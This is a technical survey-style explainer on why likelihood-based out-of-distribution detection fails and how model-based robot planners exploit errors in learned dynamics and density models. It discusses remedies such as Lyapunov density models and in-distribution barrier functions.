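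Information theory helps to explain this. The average log-likelihood of a dataset Q under a model p_θ equals −H(Q) − KL(Q‖p_θ), where H(Q) is the entropy of Q and the KL divergence measures how badly the model fits Q. *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection* (2026) builds on a comparison of this kind. A simple dataset has low entropy, so it can have a high likelihood even when the model fits it poorly. In the 2018 experiments, a Glow trained on house numbers assigned them 2.057 bits per dimension, while the Glow trained on CIFAR-10 assigned them 2.389. The poor fit added only about 0.33 bits, far less than the gap of about 1.4 bits between 2.057 and the 3.464 for held-out CIFAR-10 images.

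A model trained on images of animals and vehicles encodes images of house numbers nearly as well as a model trained on them. This fits what Kirichenko and colleagues (2020) argue in *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data*: flows reach high likelihoods through local pixel correlations and generic graphical features, which most photographs share. To test this, they changed the flow's layers to favour the content of the images. Detection improved, but likelihoods got worse.

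Standard networks can still represent a density that avoids the error. Zhang and colleagues trained a PixelCNN++ to assign lower density to particular unfamiliar images, and the likelihoods of familiar images stayed high. Ordinary maximum-likelihood training doesn't produce such densities, and the extra training requires examples of the inputs the guard should reject.

### Density depends on the coordinates

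*Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* (Le Lan and Dinh, 2020) argues that even a perfect density model can't be relied on to detect unfamiliar inputs. Density is probability per unit of volume, and volume depends on the coordinates used to describe the input. An invertible change of coordinates loses no information, but it divides the density at each point by the factor by which it stretches volume there. If that factor varies between points, the change can alter which inputs have higher density.

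"Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection" proves that, for any strictly positive density on a convex space, some continuous invertible change of coordinates gives the points any continuous density values we choose, as long as those values stay above a positive minimum. In two or more dimensions, a change of coordinates can also swap the densities of two chosen points without changing the overall distribution. Typicality tests have the same weakness because they also depend on log-density.

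The problem can arise without an unusual transformation. In one example, black pixels are about 1,000 times as common as white ones but spread over a volume of colour space 1,000 times as large, so the two have equal density. A density threshold can't single out the rare white pixels, though a viewer would notice them immediately.

Zhang and colleagues reply that an input with zero density has zero density in all coordinates, so a perfect model would still reject images of house numbers. Le Lan and Dinh answer that adding a little Gaussian noise makes every density positive, and that an anomaly may be rare without being impossible. Zhang and colleagues' reply is little help to a planner, because a guard with threshold c must reject inputs that are rare but possible, and which inputs fall below c depends on the coordinates.

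The density of a robot state also depends on the units of its coordinates. Changing one position axis from metres to centimetres divides the density by 100, so a guard with the same threshold c becomes 100 times stricter. The order of the densities stays the same, so setting c to accept a fixed share of the training data removes the problem.

A nonlinear change of variable can even reverse which of two inputs has the higher density. Suppose the delivery firm's logs have a density of 0.02 per m/s at a speed of 2 m/s and 0.06 per m/s at 20 m/s. The same motion can be described by braking distance, v²/(2a), with a deceleration a of 5 m/s². The density per metre is the density per m/s times a/v, which gives 0.05 at the lower speed and 0.015 at the higher one. A threshold of 0.03 therefore rejects the slow van when the variable is speed and the fast van when it is braking distance, although the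 logs and the vans are identical.

The log-density error is the same in every coordinate system, because the stretching factor multiplies both the estimate and the true density. A bound ε_p on this error therefore holds in any coordinates, but the set of state-action pairs with P(s,a) ≥ c can change. A threshold protects a planner only if density, in the chosen coordinates, falls where the dynamics model becomes unreliable. In a world model, the coordinates also depend on training, so two training runs could rank the same images differently by density.

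### Three separate faults

When training data are too few, many density models fit them equally well but assign different densities elsewhere. *Bayesian Variational Autoencoders for Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2019) notes that fitting a single model hides these differences. More data would reduce the problem. A shortage of data is probably not the main reason for the failure on house numbers, since five Glow models made almost the same mistake, though they may have agreed only because they shared an architecture and training data.

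If the model class is wrong, more data won't help. *Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection with Batch Normalization* (2019) gives a one-dimensional example in which the best-fitting Gaussian peaks at a point that is highly atypical of the data. Similarly, if vans always pass a traffic island on the left or the right, a Gaussian fitted to their positions peaks on the island, where no van drives. Much of the evidence from image models points to this kind of fault, if the model class includes the inductive biases of the architecture and training as well as the functions the model can represent.

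Even a perfect density estimate can fail, because density can be the wrong quantity, as the change of coordinates shows. The Gaussian centre is a less clear example for planning, because a dynamics model may predict well in the middle of its data even where there are no recorded states. The effect also shrinks in low dimensions. The simulated hopping robot has 15 state and action dimensions in total. For a Gaussian with that many dimensions, the log-density at the centre is only about 7.5 nats higher than at a typical sample, and about one sample in 650 falls within half the typical distance from the centre. Scarce data and the choice of coordinates are therefore more likely problems for a robot with a short state vector, while the image results apply more directly to a robot that uses camera images.

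### Likelihood ratios and their limits

Some repairs divide the density by that of a background model. *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2019) does this to remove the influence of background statistics, such as the many empty pixels around a digit. Serrà and colleagues use a general image compressor as the background model, so they subtract the compressed size from the negative log-likelihood. These ratios don't depend on the coordinates, because the stretching factor cancels, but they require a guess about how unfamiliar inputs are distributed.

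Kamkari and colleagues compared several repairs on the same trained models, in both the hard direction and the easy one.

| Method | CIFAR-10 model, SVHN unfamiliar | SVHN model, CIFAR-10 unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|
| Flow: likelihood | 0.063 | 0.987 |
| Flow: complexity correction | 0.835 | 0.771 |
| Flow: likelihood ratio | 0.299 | 0.302 |
| Flow: likelihood and dimension | 0.936 | 0.987 |
| Diffusion: likelihood | 0.064 | 0.996 |
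| Diffusion: reconstruction error | 0.876 | 0.984 |
| Diffusion: likelihood and dimension | 0.944 | 0.996 |

The complexity correction and the likelihood ratio were less accurate than plain likelihood in cases where plain likelihood already worked, which suggests that their designers had fitted them to its well-known failures. The inventors of the dimension method ran this comparison. In its own paper, the complexity correction had scored 0.950 on CIFAR-10 against SVHN, with a different model.

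Zhang and colleagues prove that any test based on a summary of a single input does no better than chance on some unfamiliar distributions. For example, if each sample from a two-dimensional Gaussian is moved onto a diagonal line, keeping its distance from the centre, the samples' densities under the original Gaussian have exactly the same distribution as before. The best detector therefore depends on which unfamiliar inputs one expects. *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Järve, Haavel and Kull, 2025) shows that likelihood is optimal if those inputs are uniformly distributed, but a distribution that is uniform in one set of coordinates may not be uniform in another.

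### What has replaced raw likelihood

In 2025 and 2026, researchers already treated the unreliability of raw likelihood as established. Raw likelihood still appears alongside newer scores in comparisons such as *OOD Detection for EEG-based Machine Learning in High-Risk Environments* (2026). *Out-of-Distribution Detection in Medical Imaging via Diffusion Trajectories* (2025) notes that exact likelihoods from diffusion models have the same limitations as other likelihoods. Most newer methods keep the generative model but use it to compute a score other than likelihood.

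*SCOPED* (Barkley, 2025) combines the squared length of a diffusion model's score (the gradient of the log-density) with the curvature of the log-density. On the 1,000-dimensional Gaussian, the squared length is about 1,000 for a typical sample and zero at the centre, while the total curvature has size 1,000 everywhere. Their ratio is therefore about 1 for a typical sample and 0 at the centre, so it distinguishes the centre from typical samples even though the centre has the highest likelihood. For other data, the ratio for familiar inputs may not be 1, so the method learns the usual range from familiar examples. In its simplest form, it needs one pass through the network and one derivative calculation, which matters when a planner checks thousands of candidates. *EigenScore* (2025) instead uses the covariance of the model's uncertainty about the clean image behind a noisy one.

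Bomatter, Geary and Gouk (2026), in *The Signal in the Noise*, examine the vector z in flows and find that unfamiliar images produce z-vectors that are highly atypical of Gaussian noise in ways the likelihood misses. Their test works on single images, so it doesn't need batches, and it requires no unfamiliar examples. It strictly controls the rate of false alarms, but this does not limit how many unfamiliar inputs pass.

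Other work uses features from a neural network instead of pixels. Järve and colleagues train a diffusion model on the features of an image classifier, and *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning* (2026) applies a score-and-curvature statistic to the features of large pretrained networks. Choosing features is a choice of coordinates, so Le Lan and Dinh's objection still holds in principle. In practice, a network trained on much broader data may supply the prior knowledge that Le Lan and Dinh say a detector needs. There may be no comparable network for a robot's joint angles and speeds.

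The diffusion-based methods also have the problem they are meant to solve, because the learned score is unreliable on unfamiliar inputs, as *Geometry over Density* (2026) points out. An erratic score can reveal an unfamiliar input only if it falls outside the range seen on familiar inputs, and ordinary training does not ensure that it will.

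## Why does a planner find the estimator's mistakes?

A planner picks its inputs by their predicted score, so an error that would almost never show up in a test on held-out data can determine which plan it executes. This happens because rare inputs come up more often in planning than in the training data, and because, among the inputs it considers, the planner favours those that the model overrates.

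### From average error to error under the planner

Let e(s,a) be the size of a model's error at a state and action, P the distribution of the training data, and q the distribution of the states and actions in the planner's chosen plans. Then

E_q[e] = Σ q·e = Σ P·(q/P)·e = E_P[(q/P)·e].

The planner's average error is therefore the average error on the training distribution, with each input weighted by the density ratio q/P. This holds only if P is positive wherever q is. Where P is zero, the data contain no information about the error.

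Suppose 0.01% of the delivery firm's log entries come from a gravel shortcut, and the predicted journey time is wrong by 30 minutes there and by 1 minute elsewhere. The average error on the logs is 1.003 minutes. If the planner chooses the shortcut for half of its journeys, q/P is 5,000 there and the planner's average error is 15.5 minutes. A held-out test on 1,000 independent entries would probably not reveal the problem, since there is a 90% chance that none of them come from the shortcut.

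In offline reinforcement learning, which learns how to act from a fixed dataset, researchers call the largest value of this ratio the concentrability coefficient. *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning* (2021) defines C^π as the smallest constant that q/P never exceeds when q is the distribution of states and actions that a policy π visits, so E_q[e] ≤ C^π·E_P[e]. In the shortcut example, this gives a bound of about 5,000 minutes, far above the true value of 15.5 minutes, because the bound must hold even if all of the error is where the ratio is largest.

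The coefficient can be very large. If the recorded behaviour chose between two actions at random, any particular sequence of 20 actions had a probability of about one in a million, so a planner that always executes that sequence can have a ratio of about a million. Early theory nevertheless required a bound on the ratio for every possible policy. *Provably Good Batch Reinforcement Learning Without Great Exploration* (2020) uses a choice between a good and a bad option to show why this requirement is too strict. If the data contain mostly the good option, learning to choose it should be easy, but the bound must also cover policies that choose the bad one.

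Later work often uses only C\*, the coefficient of the best policy. It is always at least 1, and *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes data with a C\* near 1 as expert data. Some condition of this kind is necessary, because *Information-Theoretic Considerations in Batch Reinforcement Learning* (2019) proves that learning can take exponentially many samples without one. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states that the data alone can't support consistent improvement if C\* is infinite, and that nobody can compute C\* exactly from data because the best policy is unknown.

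A small C\* means that the data cover a good plan, but an ordinary planner may still choose a different one. The firm's logs cover the valley road well, but the planner sends the van over the icy pass. A density guard limits the ratio for the plans the planner chooses. If P is at least c wherever the planner goes, and q is never more than M, the ratio q/P is at most M/c. If the log-density estimate is off by up to ε_p, the limit rises to M·e^(ε_p)/c.

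This limit is useless if the planner concentrates on a single point of a continuous space, because q then has no maximum. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) gives an example with a treatment whose strength t is spread evenly between 0 and 1 in the data. The outcome rises in a straight line to its maximum at t = 1 − ε, then drops to zero at t = 1. A line through the origin, fitted with unlimited data, has a root-mean-square error of only about 6% of the maximum outcome when ε = 0.01. But the fitted line keeps rising, so the optimizer chooses t = 1, where the model predicts 99.5% of the maximum and the true outcome is zero. A density guard would allow this choice, since the data are equally dense from 0 to 1.

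Checking the choice with a second model trained on separate data doesn't reveal the mistake, because the second model makes it too. Bastani and colleagues simulated the assignment of refugees to cities. They set the outcomes so that no assignment could do better than a random one, but model-based evaluation estimated employment gains of about 60%.

### The optimizer's curse

Smith and Winkler (2006) showed in *The Optimizer's Curse* that the option with the highest estimate tends to be worth less than its estimate, even if every estimate is right on average. Suppose three options all have a true value of zero, and their estimates have independent normal errors with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates will exceed the true value by 0.85 on average.

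The direction of the bias doesn't depend on the errors being normal or independent, because the average of a maximum is never lower than the maximum of the averages. This is a case of Jensen's inequality, and *Optimizer's Information Criterion* (2023) applies it to decisions fitted to data. The size of the bias depends on the errors and the number of options. For N equally good options with independent normal errors, *Decision System Engineering* (2026) gives the average overestimate as the standard deviation of the error times the expected maximum of N standard normal draws. That expected maximum is about 1.5 for 10 options, 2.5 for 100 and 3.9 for 10,000.

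The effect is smaller when the options' true values differ. According to Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction to their paper, the average disappointment with three options falls to 0.54 when the true values are one standard deviation apart, and to 0.07 when they are three standard deviations apart.

In planning, the errors are also larger where data are scarce. Suppose 100 familiar plans have errors with a standard deviation of 0.1, 100 unfamiliar plans have errors with a standard deviation of 1, and all 200 plans are equally good. On average, the highest estimate among the familiar plans is 0.25 too high and the highest among the unfamiliar plans is 2.5 too high, so the planner nearly always picks an unfamiliar plan. It would still do so if every unfamiliar plan were worse by 1.

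Smith and Winkler propose combining each estimate with a prior expectation, which pulls the more uncertain estimates further towards the prior. This would correct the preference for unfamiliar plans, but it requires knowing how uncertain each estimate is, which is difficult where data are scarce.

The bias can also build up when an algorithm takes a maximum repeatedly. Q-learning estimates the long-run value of each action and updates its estimates using the highest estimated value in the next state. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that overestimation makes the number of samples Q-learning needs grow as the fourth power of the effective planning horizon. The number grows as the third power when there is only one action, and so no maximum to take. For a horizon of 100 steps, the difference is a factor of 100, ignoring constants and logarithms.

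### Ten thousand plans and one density check

Selection affects a density guard in the same way. Suppose a planner considers 10,000 plans that are all out of distribution, and the true log-density of each is below the threshold by three standard deviations of the density model's error. If that error is normal with mean zero, each plan passes by mistake with probability 0.00135, so about 13 pass on average. If the errors are also independent, the chance that none passes is about one in 700,000.

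The guard has classified 99.87% of the plans correctly, but a single mistake can lead the planner to execute an unfamiliar plan. If the dynamics model predicts more reward for the 13 misclassified plans than for familiar ones, the planner executes one of them, probably one whose reward the model overestimates. If the estimator's error has a standard deviation of 1 nat, that plan's true density is about 5% of the threshold. The number of candidates is realistic, since the common configuration of the cross-entropy method evaluates 9,000 candidates each time it plans.

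A stricter threshold quickly reduces the number of false passes. If 10,000 plans are each four standard deviations short of the threshold, the expected number is 0.3, and at five it is 0.003. However, the log-density error grows as data become scarcer, so the same margin in nats amounts to fewer standard deviations in the regions where the threshold is most needed. A shared bias is also harmful because it changes how many plans exceed a fixed threshold, even though it doesn't change which plan has the highest estimate. If the plans are three standard deviations short and the model overestimates all 10,000 log-densities by one, about 228 pass.

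Assuming independent errors is unrealistic, because a trained density model has a fixed error at each point and similar errors at nearby points. This correlation doesn't change the expected number of false passes, but it makes them occur in clusters. Suppose the 10,000 plans form 100 groups of near-identical plans, with the same error throughout each group. The planner effectively has 100 tries instead of 10,000. The chance of any false pass drops to 13%, but if one plan falsely passes, so do the other 99 in its group. With 1,000 groups of ten, the chance is 74%.

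The density model's errors are fixed, so replanning from a similar state doesn't create new ones. If the model happens to have no gap near the current state, repeated searches there remain safe, but once the planner has found a gap, it will probably find it again.

### Gradient search and sampling search

The 10,000 plans in this example are random tries, but most planners use the results of earlier tries to choose later ones. A gradient-based planner calculates how the predicted score changes with each action and adjusts all the actions at once. Suppose a plan consists of 100 numbers, and each has a direction in which the model's error raises the predicted score by w per unit moved. Moving every number by δ in its favourable direction raises the score by 100wδ. Moving each up or down at random typically changes the score by only 10wδ, and the chance of getting all 100 directions right is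 about 10^−30. A single gradient calculation finds all 100. Image researchers use the same calculation to construct adversarial examples, which are inputs with small changes chosen to mislead a network.

The cross-entropy method uses only the scores of its samples, not the gradient. If few samples land on a narrow peak in the predicted score, that peak has little influence on the distribution fitted to the best samples. This probably makes the method less sensitive to isolated errors.

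Agrawal, Kalra and colleagues (2025), in *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning*, compared gradient search with the cross-entropy method on the world model DINO-WM. On PointMaze, a maze navigation task, they measured the gap between the model's predicted distance to the goal and the real distance after executing the plan. During gradient search the predicted distance fell while the real one did not, so the gap grew. With the cross-entropy method there was practically no gap.

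They then tried two ways of retraining the model. The first executed the gradient planner's plans in a simulator and added the results to the training data. The second altered the recorded actions and latent states slightly, in the direction that most increased the model's error, and trained the model to predict the original next state.

| Search and model | PointMaze | Wall | Push-T |
|---|---|---|---|
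| Gradient, original model | 68% | 80% | 76% |
| Gradient, retrained on planner's trajectories | 88% | 80% | 76% |
| Gradient, adversarially retrained | 98% | 96% | 92% |
| Cross-entropy method, original model | 92% | 82% | 92% |

Adding the planner's own trajectories improved success only on PointMaze, and it didn't reduce the gap there. Adversarial training reduced the gap and made the predicted score vary more smoothly with the actions. Agrawal and colleagues conclude that missing data are not necessarily the cause of the gap and that a smooth score is crucial. The first conclusion is plausible, but the experiment doesn't rule out missing data, because a retrained model may have new errors where the earlier plans never went. Adversarial training also exposes the model to inputs outside the dataset, so we can't tell whether smoothness or better coverage reduced the gap.

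Sampling may be robust partly because it is a weaker search. On a body-pose task with 48 action dimensions, the cross-entropy method did worse than gradient search at the longest horizon, even with the original model. It is also vulnerable to model errors. Some of the *Skill-JEPA* experiments suggest that more rounds of refinement can make its plans worse.

The same difference should apply to a density guard. If the planner adds the estimated log-density to its score and follows the gradient of the sum, it can find the density model's errors as efficiently as it finds the dynamics model's. A guard that only accepts or rejects finished plans gives the search less information to exploit.

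### Restricting what the planner proposes

Another approach keeps q close to the data by limiting the candidates that the planner considers. *Skill-JEPA* has the planner search over short vectors, called skills, instead of action sequences. It trains an autoencoder to turn each recorded sequence of four actions into a skill, and to turn skills back into actions suited to the current state. A training penalty pulls the skills towards a standard Gaussian, from which common planners draw their first candidates. The world model learns to predict the effects of skills, so those first candidates resemble its training inputs.

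In symbols, the bound on the error of the first candidates is

E_π₀[e] ≤ E_data[e] + B·√(KL/2),

where π₀ is the planner's initial distribution, B is the largest possible error, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of π₀ from the distribution of skills used in training at the same state. Since no error exceeds B, a few inputs with an enormous density ratio can't dominate this bound as they can with concentrability. The penalty reaches B at a divergence of 2 nats, and beyond that the bound says nothing.

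Across three world models and four standard tasks, planning with skills instead of raw actions raised average success from 42% to 62% on goals 80 steps away. On AntMaze, where a four-legged robot walks through a maze, success on goals two cells away rose from 0.4% to 38%. Without the Gaussian penalty, skills did no better than raw actions on one task and clearly worse on the other three. With the penalty, skills made the model more accurate where the planner sampled, but not on the dataset. With raw actions, the model's error on the planner's first candidates was several times its error on recorded actions. But lower error doesn't explain every gain. On Push-T, success on distant goals improved although predictions over long rollouts did not, perhaps because skills focus the search on useful behaviour.

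The bound no longer holds once the planner refits its proposals. The cross-entropy method keeps 30 of 300 candidates and builds the next round on them, and their average error can be up to ten times that of the full set. On Two-Rooms, a navigation task, picking the best of 9,000 skill sequences from a single round succeeded on 94% of goals 80 steps away, while thirty rounds of refinement with the same total number of model evaluations succeeded on 69%. On Push-T, refinement raised success from 22% to 33%, so the benefit of a better search can outweigh the extra exposure to model errors.

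*Back on Track* searches near an existing policy's actions. The policy acts until a learned monitor detects an apparent loss of progress. The planner then takes the policy's next ten proposed actions and varies them only along 13 directions, out of a possible 60, that account for 98% of the variation in recorded action sequences. It executes the first few actions of the best plan and returns control to the policy.

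On ten simulated tabletop tasks, this raised success from 72.6% to 81.5% over 3,000 paired trials. The interventions turned 369 failures into successes and 102 successes into failures. On a real robot arm opening a lunchbox, success rose from 40% (120 trials) to 60% (50 trials). These gains come from the whole system. To isolate the effect of the recorded directions, a comparison on four of the simulated tasks replaced them with generic smooth noise, which lowered success from 80.9% to 76.2%.

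Some exploitation remained. The only task where success fell, by one percentage point, was placing a wine bottle on a cabinet. The world model predicted successful grasps that didn't happen, and the robot sometimes tipped the bottle over. Even plans close to a competent policy's actions can exploit the model's errors about something as delicate as a grasp.

Both restrictions also depend on the data they are learned from. When *Back on Track* used only 200 recordings of the policy, without the additional demonstrations, its gain on a drawer-opening task fell from 27 to 14.7 percentage points. In *Skill-JEPA*, the network that turns skills into actions takes as input the state in which each skill begins. For every skill after the first, the world model predicts that state, so a prediction error can also change which actions the planner proposes.

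## Why is it not enough to check the density of each step?

A planner can leave its training data even if it knows every density exactly and takes only steps that pass the density check, because a familiar step can lead to a state where every further step is unfamiliar. *Keeping learning-based control safe by regulating distributional shift* (Kang, 2022) compares this to a drone flying towards a tree. A rule that forbids only actions causing a crash in the next time step lets the drone fly straight on while the tree is still some way off. By the time the rule applies, the drone can't turn fast enough. Kang calls a state irrecoverable if it is acceptable in itself but leads to a violation whatever the controller does next.

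### A planner that looks two steps ahead

Kang and colleagues constructed a small example in which a density check fails in this way. States and actions are integers, and each action adds its value to the state. The system starts at 0. The reward for a step equals the action, so moving one place right earns 1 and moving one place left costs 1. The planner knows the dynamics and the densities perfectly, looks H steps ahead, and may use only steps with a density of at least c. For H = 2, the data have this distribution:

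| State | Action | Density |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | 1/6 |
| −1 | −1 | 1/6 |
| −2 | 0 (stay) | 1/6 |
| 0 | +1 | 1/6 |
| 1 | +1 | 1/6 |
| 2 | each of 0, 1, …, K−1 | 1/(6K) |

All other state-action pairs have zero density. Let c be 1/6, the highest threshold that any two-step plan from state 0 can meet. Only two plans pass: two steps right, with a total reward of 2, and two steps left, with a total reward of −2. The planner chooses to go right and executes the first step.

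At state 1 the planner looks for a new two-step plan and finds none, because the second step would start from state 2, where no action has a density above 1/(6K). It can't turn back either, since the data contain no leftward move from state 1. With K = 100, its best option is to move to state 2 and stay there at a density of 1/600. If it had gone left, it could have stayed at state −2 forever at a density of 1/6.

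A planner that looked three steps ahead would have avoided this trap, but for any horizon H, a similar dataset can place the trap H steps away. Kang and colleagues note that planners with learned models often look only 10 or 20 steps ahead, though the task can be 150 times longer. Looking further takes more computation and lets prediction errors accumulate.

The example shows that the planner leaves the data, but not that this does any harm. The true dynamics are the same everywhere, and the route to the right earns more reward. State 2 makes up a sixth of the data, as much as state 1. Only the individual actions there are rare, because the recorded player chose among K of them at random. A dynamics model might predict the results of all those actions well from a few examples, and the low density matters only if it can't.

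### Lyapunov functions and control-invariant sets

Control theorists have long dealt with the same problem for physical limits. They call a set of states control-invariant if, from every state in it, some sequence of actions keeps the system inside forever. Suppose a system doubles its state at every step and the controller can add any number between −1 and 1, giving s_{t+1} = 2s_t + a_t. The interval from −1 to 1 is control-invariant. Even at the edge, 1, the action −1 keeps the state at 1. The interval from −1.5 to 1.5 is not control-invariant, because from 1.1 even the strongest correction leads to 1.2, then 1.4, then 1.8. If the data densely cover this interval, a check of the next two states finds nothing wrong at 1.1, although the system is already certain to leave the interval.

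A control Lyapunov function helps to find control-invariant sets. It assigns each state an energy W(s), which is zero at an equilibrium point (a state that some action can hold still) and positive everywhere else. From every state, some action must lead to a state whose energy is no higher. The controller can then keep the energy from rising, so the states with energy up to any given level form a control-invariant set. In the doubling system, W(s) = |s| works between −1 and 1. The best action turns |s| into 2|s| − 1, or into zero if that is negative, and in this range the result is never more than |s|.

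Such a function measures how far the system is from an equilibrium point, regardless of where there are data. Kang and colleagues replaced the equilibrium point with the data distribution.

### The Lyapunov density model

A Lyapunov density model (LDM) is a continuous function G(s,a) that meets two conditions for every state s and action a:

1. Some next action a′ satisfies G(f(s,a), a′) ≤ G(s,a).
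2. G(s,a) ≥ −log P(s,a).

Kang and colleagues prove that, for any threshold c, the pairs with G(s,a) ≤ −log c form a control-invariant set in which the density is always at least c. By condition 1, any pair in the set can be followed by an action whose G is no higher, so the next pair is also in the set, and the same holds at every later step. Condition 2 then gives −log P ≤ G ≤ −log c at every step, so P ≥ c.

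Many functions meet both conditions, and some are useless. If −log P never exceeds 10, the constant function G = 10 is an LDM, but it either permits everything or forbids everything. The most useful LDM permits as much as possible at each threshold. If it is continuous, it has the closed form

G(s_0, a_0) = min over a_1, a_2, … of max over t ≥ 0 of −log P(s_t, a_t).

The formula finds the least familiar step in each possible future, then picks the future in which that step is most familiar. So e^(−G) is the lowest density the system must pass through if the controller acts as well as possible from then on.

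In the integer example with K = 100, moving left from state 0 has G = log 6 ≈ 1.79, because every later step can have density 1/6. Moving right has G = log 600 ≈ 6.40, because the best continuation ends at state 2 with density 1/600. Both moves have the same density, 1/6, so only the LDM distinguishes them. With c = 1/6, the constraint G ≤ log 6 rules out moving right, so even a planner that looks only one step ahead avoids the trap.

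How much an LDM permits depends on which actions were recorded in the data. Kang and colleagues computed the closed form for a two-dimensional system that spirals outwards unless the controller pushes it back. When the recorded actions were random with mean zero, the data were densest at weak actions, which can't hold the system in place except near the centre. The control-invariant set at a high density was therefore very small. When the data came from a noisy stabilising controller, the set kept most of the volume of the dense region, because actions that keep the system in that region were also common in the data.

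### Learning an LDM from recordings

For the spiralling system, Kang and colleagues used the true dynamics and divided the states and actions into a grid of about 4 million cells. The computation took about a minute on a laptop. Their hopping robot has 15 dimensions, so even ten points per axis would require 10^15 cells. They therefore train neural networks for larger systems.

They first fit a normalising flow to the recorded states and actions, which gives an estimate E(s,a) of −log P(s,a). Starting from G = E, they then repeatedly apply the update

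G(s,a) ← max{E(s,a), γ · min over a′ of G(f(s,a), a′)}.

The update raises the value of a step whenever even the best next step is less familiar. With γ = 1 and exact calculations, k updates account for the next k steps, and the values converge to the closed form wherever it is finite. In the integer example, the first update raises the value of moving right in state 1 from 1.79 to 6.40, and the second does the same for moving right in state 0.

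A discount factor γ below 1 makes the theory easier, but it also reduces the weight of unfamiliar steps in the distant future. With γ = 0.9, a value of 6.40 ten steps ahead counts as only 2.23. Kang and colleagues used γ = 1 in two of their three tasks and 0.9 in the other.

Finding the best next action exactly is too slow when actions are continuous, so the practical algorithm uses two networks, as in actor-critic reinforcement learning. The critic estimates G, and the actor learns to propose the action with the lowest G. For each recorded transition from s and a to s′, training moves the critic's value at (s,a) towards max{E(s,a), γ·G(s′,a′)}, where a′ is the actor's proposal at s′. Training uses the recorded next state in place of f, so it doesn't need a dynamics model, but it does need values of G for proposed actions that nobody recorded.

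In model-predictive control, the planner then maximises the predicted reward subject to G(s_t,a_t) ≤ −log c at every step of the plan. If none of its sampled actions meets the constraint, it executes the actor's proposal instead.

### Experiments with a hopper, a lander and blood glucose

Kang and colleagues tested the method on three simulated tasks.

| Task | State + action dimensions | Transitions | Source of the data |
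|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper: hop to a target position | 12 + 3 | 8.5 million | Experts with added noise |
| Lunar lander: land on a target pad | 8 + 2 | 1.65 million | Expert with added noise |
| Blood glucose: keep a patient near a set level | 2 + 1 | 1 million | Standard feedback controller |

They compared the LDM with a constraint on the density of each step, a constraint on the disagreement among five dynamics models, and no constraint. They trained each method five times. At the best threshold for each method, the planner with the LDM performed best on all three tasks. The planners with the other two constraints also did better than the unconstrained planner, which rarely succeeded.

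The threshold had a large effect. With a low threshold, the hopper exploited the model's errors and fell over; with a medium one, it hopped to the target; and with a high one, it stood still. Choosing each method's threshold by its results on the task makes every method look better than it would in practice, because an engineer would have to choose before seeing those results. Kang and colleagues therefore also added up each method's rewards over a range of thresholds, to show how much the results depend on the choice.

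The planner planned only one step ahead in all three tasks. This helps the LDM, which evaluates only the real current state and a candidate action, so errors in predicted states can't affect its evaluation. But it also gives the density constraint the shortest possible horizon. The experiments don't show how much of the LDM's lead would remain against a density constraint that covers 10 or 20 steps, although the integer example proves that no fixed horizon is always enough.

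### Two patches against the LDM's own errors

The update uses the next action with the lowest G, so it selects the critic's underestimates in the same way that a planner selects a dynamics model's errors. One wrong value can be enough to make the LDM fail. In the integer example, the data contain no leftward move from state 1, so the true G of that move is infinite. If the critic assigns it a value of 1.5, state 1 appears to have a familiar way out. Moving right from state 0 then keeps its value of 1.79, and the LDM does not stop the planner from entering the trap.

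Kang and colleagues counter this with a conservative term adapted from Conservative Q-Learning, a method that lowers the estimated value of actions missing from a dataset. Here, the term raises G on actions drawn at random or proposed by the actor, most of which are unlikely to be in the data. They also train two critics and use the higher of their values for the next step. Both measures rest on the assumption that an action without data is more likely to be bad than good, and neither gives the critic any information about how unfamiliar a particular action is.

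The conservative term may also push hardest on the wrong actions. In Kang and colleagues' published formula, the push on each action is proportional to e^G. If one sampled action has G = 2 and another has G = 6, the second receives 98% of the push, although the danger comes from values of G that are too low. A strict mirror image of Conservative Q-Learning would weight the actions by e^(−G) and push mostly on the first.

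As the other patch, Kang and colleagues set the density at failure states by hand in the hopper and lunar lander tasks, to three standard deviations below the lowest density in the dataset. The update then spreads this low value backwards to the steps that lead to failure.

Kang and colleagues use the failure rate to measure how often the system leaves the data, but on these two tasks a low rate may partly reflect the information about failure that the engineers gave the LDM. The density constraint in the comparison used the flow's own output, so it apparently lacked this information. Failure labels can't explain the LDM's whole advantage, because it also did best on the blood glucose task, which had none. However, that task has only three dimensions and a million transitions, so its density is much easier to estimate than the hopper's.

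With these errors, the theorem no longer guarantees a density of at least c, but Kang and colleagues derive a weaker bound that depends on how large the errors are.

### Barrier functions that keep a system near its data

Castañeda, Nishimura and colleagues (2023), in *In-Distribution Barrier Functions*, pursue the same aim with camera images. They start from control barrier functions, which are used to keep a system inside a chosen safe set. A barrier function B is at least zero inside the set and negative outside it. At every state, some action must keep the rate of change of B at or above −α(B), where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. B may therefore fall while the system is well inside the set, but not at the boundary. If the controller's proposed action does not meet this condition, the safety filter replaces it with the closest action that does.

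Their training data contain only safe demonstrations, so they have to generate examples of states to avoid. They first train a model to imitate the demonstrator, which gives a density for each action in a given state. They then draw random actions at recorded states, keep those with a density below a threshold, use a learned dynamics model to predict the state one step later, and treat these predicted states as unsafe. They train the network to give unsafe states negative values and recorded states positive values, and to satisfy the rate condition for recorded actions.

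Castañeda and colleagues compared their filter with one that checks only the density of the next action and one that checks only ensemble disagreement. They used two simulations, one of a robot crossing a room with an obstacle in the middle and one of a car driving through a corridor with sharp turns. The table gives the share of time the system spent in a collision or, for the robot, outside the room.

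| Filter | Room | Corridor |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.7% | 81.0% |
| Action density, loosest threshold | 35.6% | 21.9% |
| Action density, strictest threshold | 2.5% | 8.8% |
| Ensemble disagreement, best threshold | 42.9% | 78.6% |
| In-distribution barrier function | 0.3% | 1.6% |

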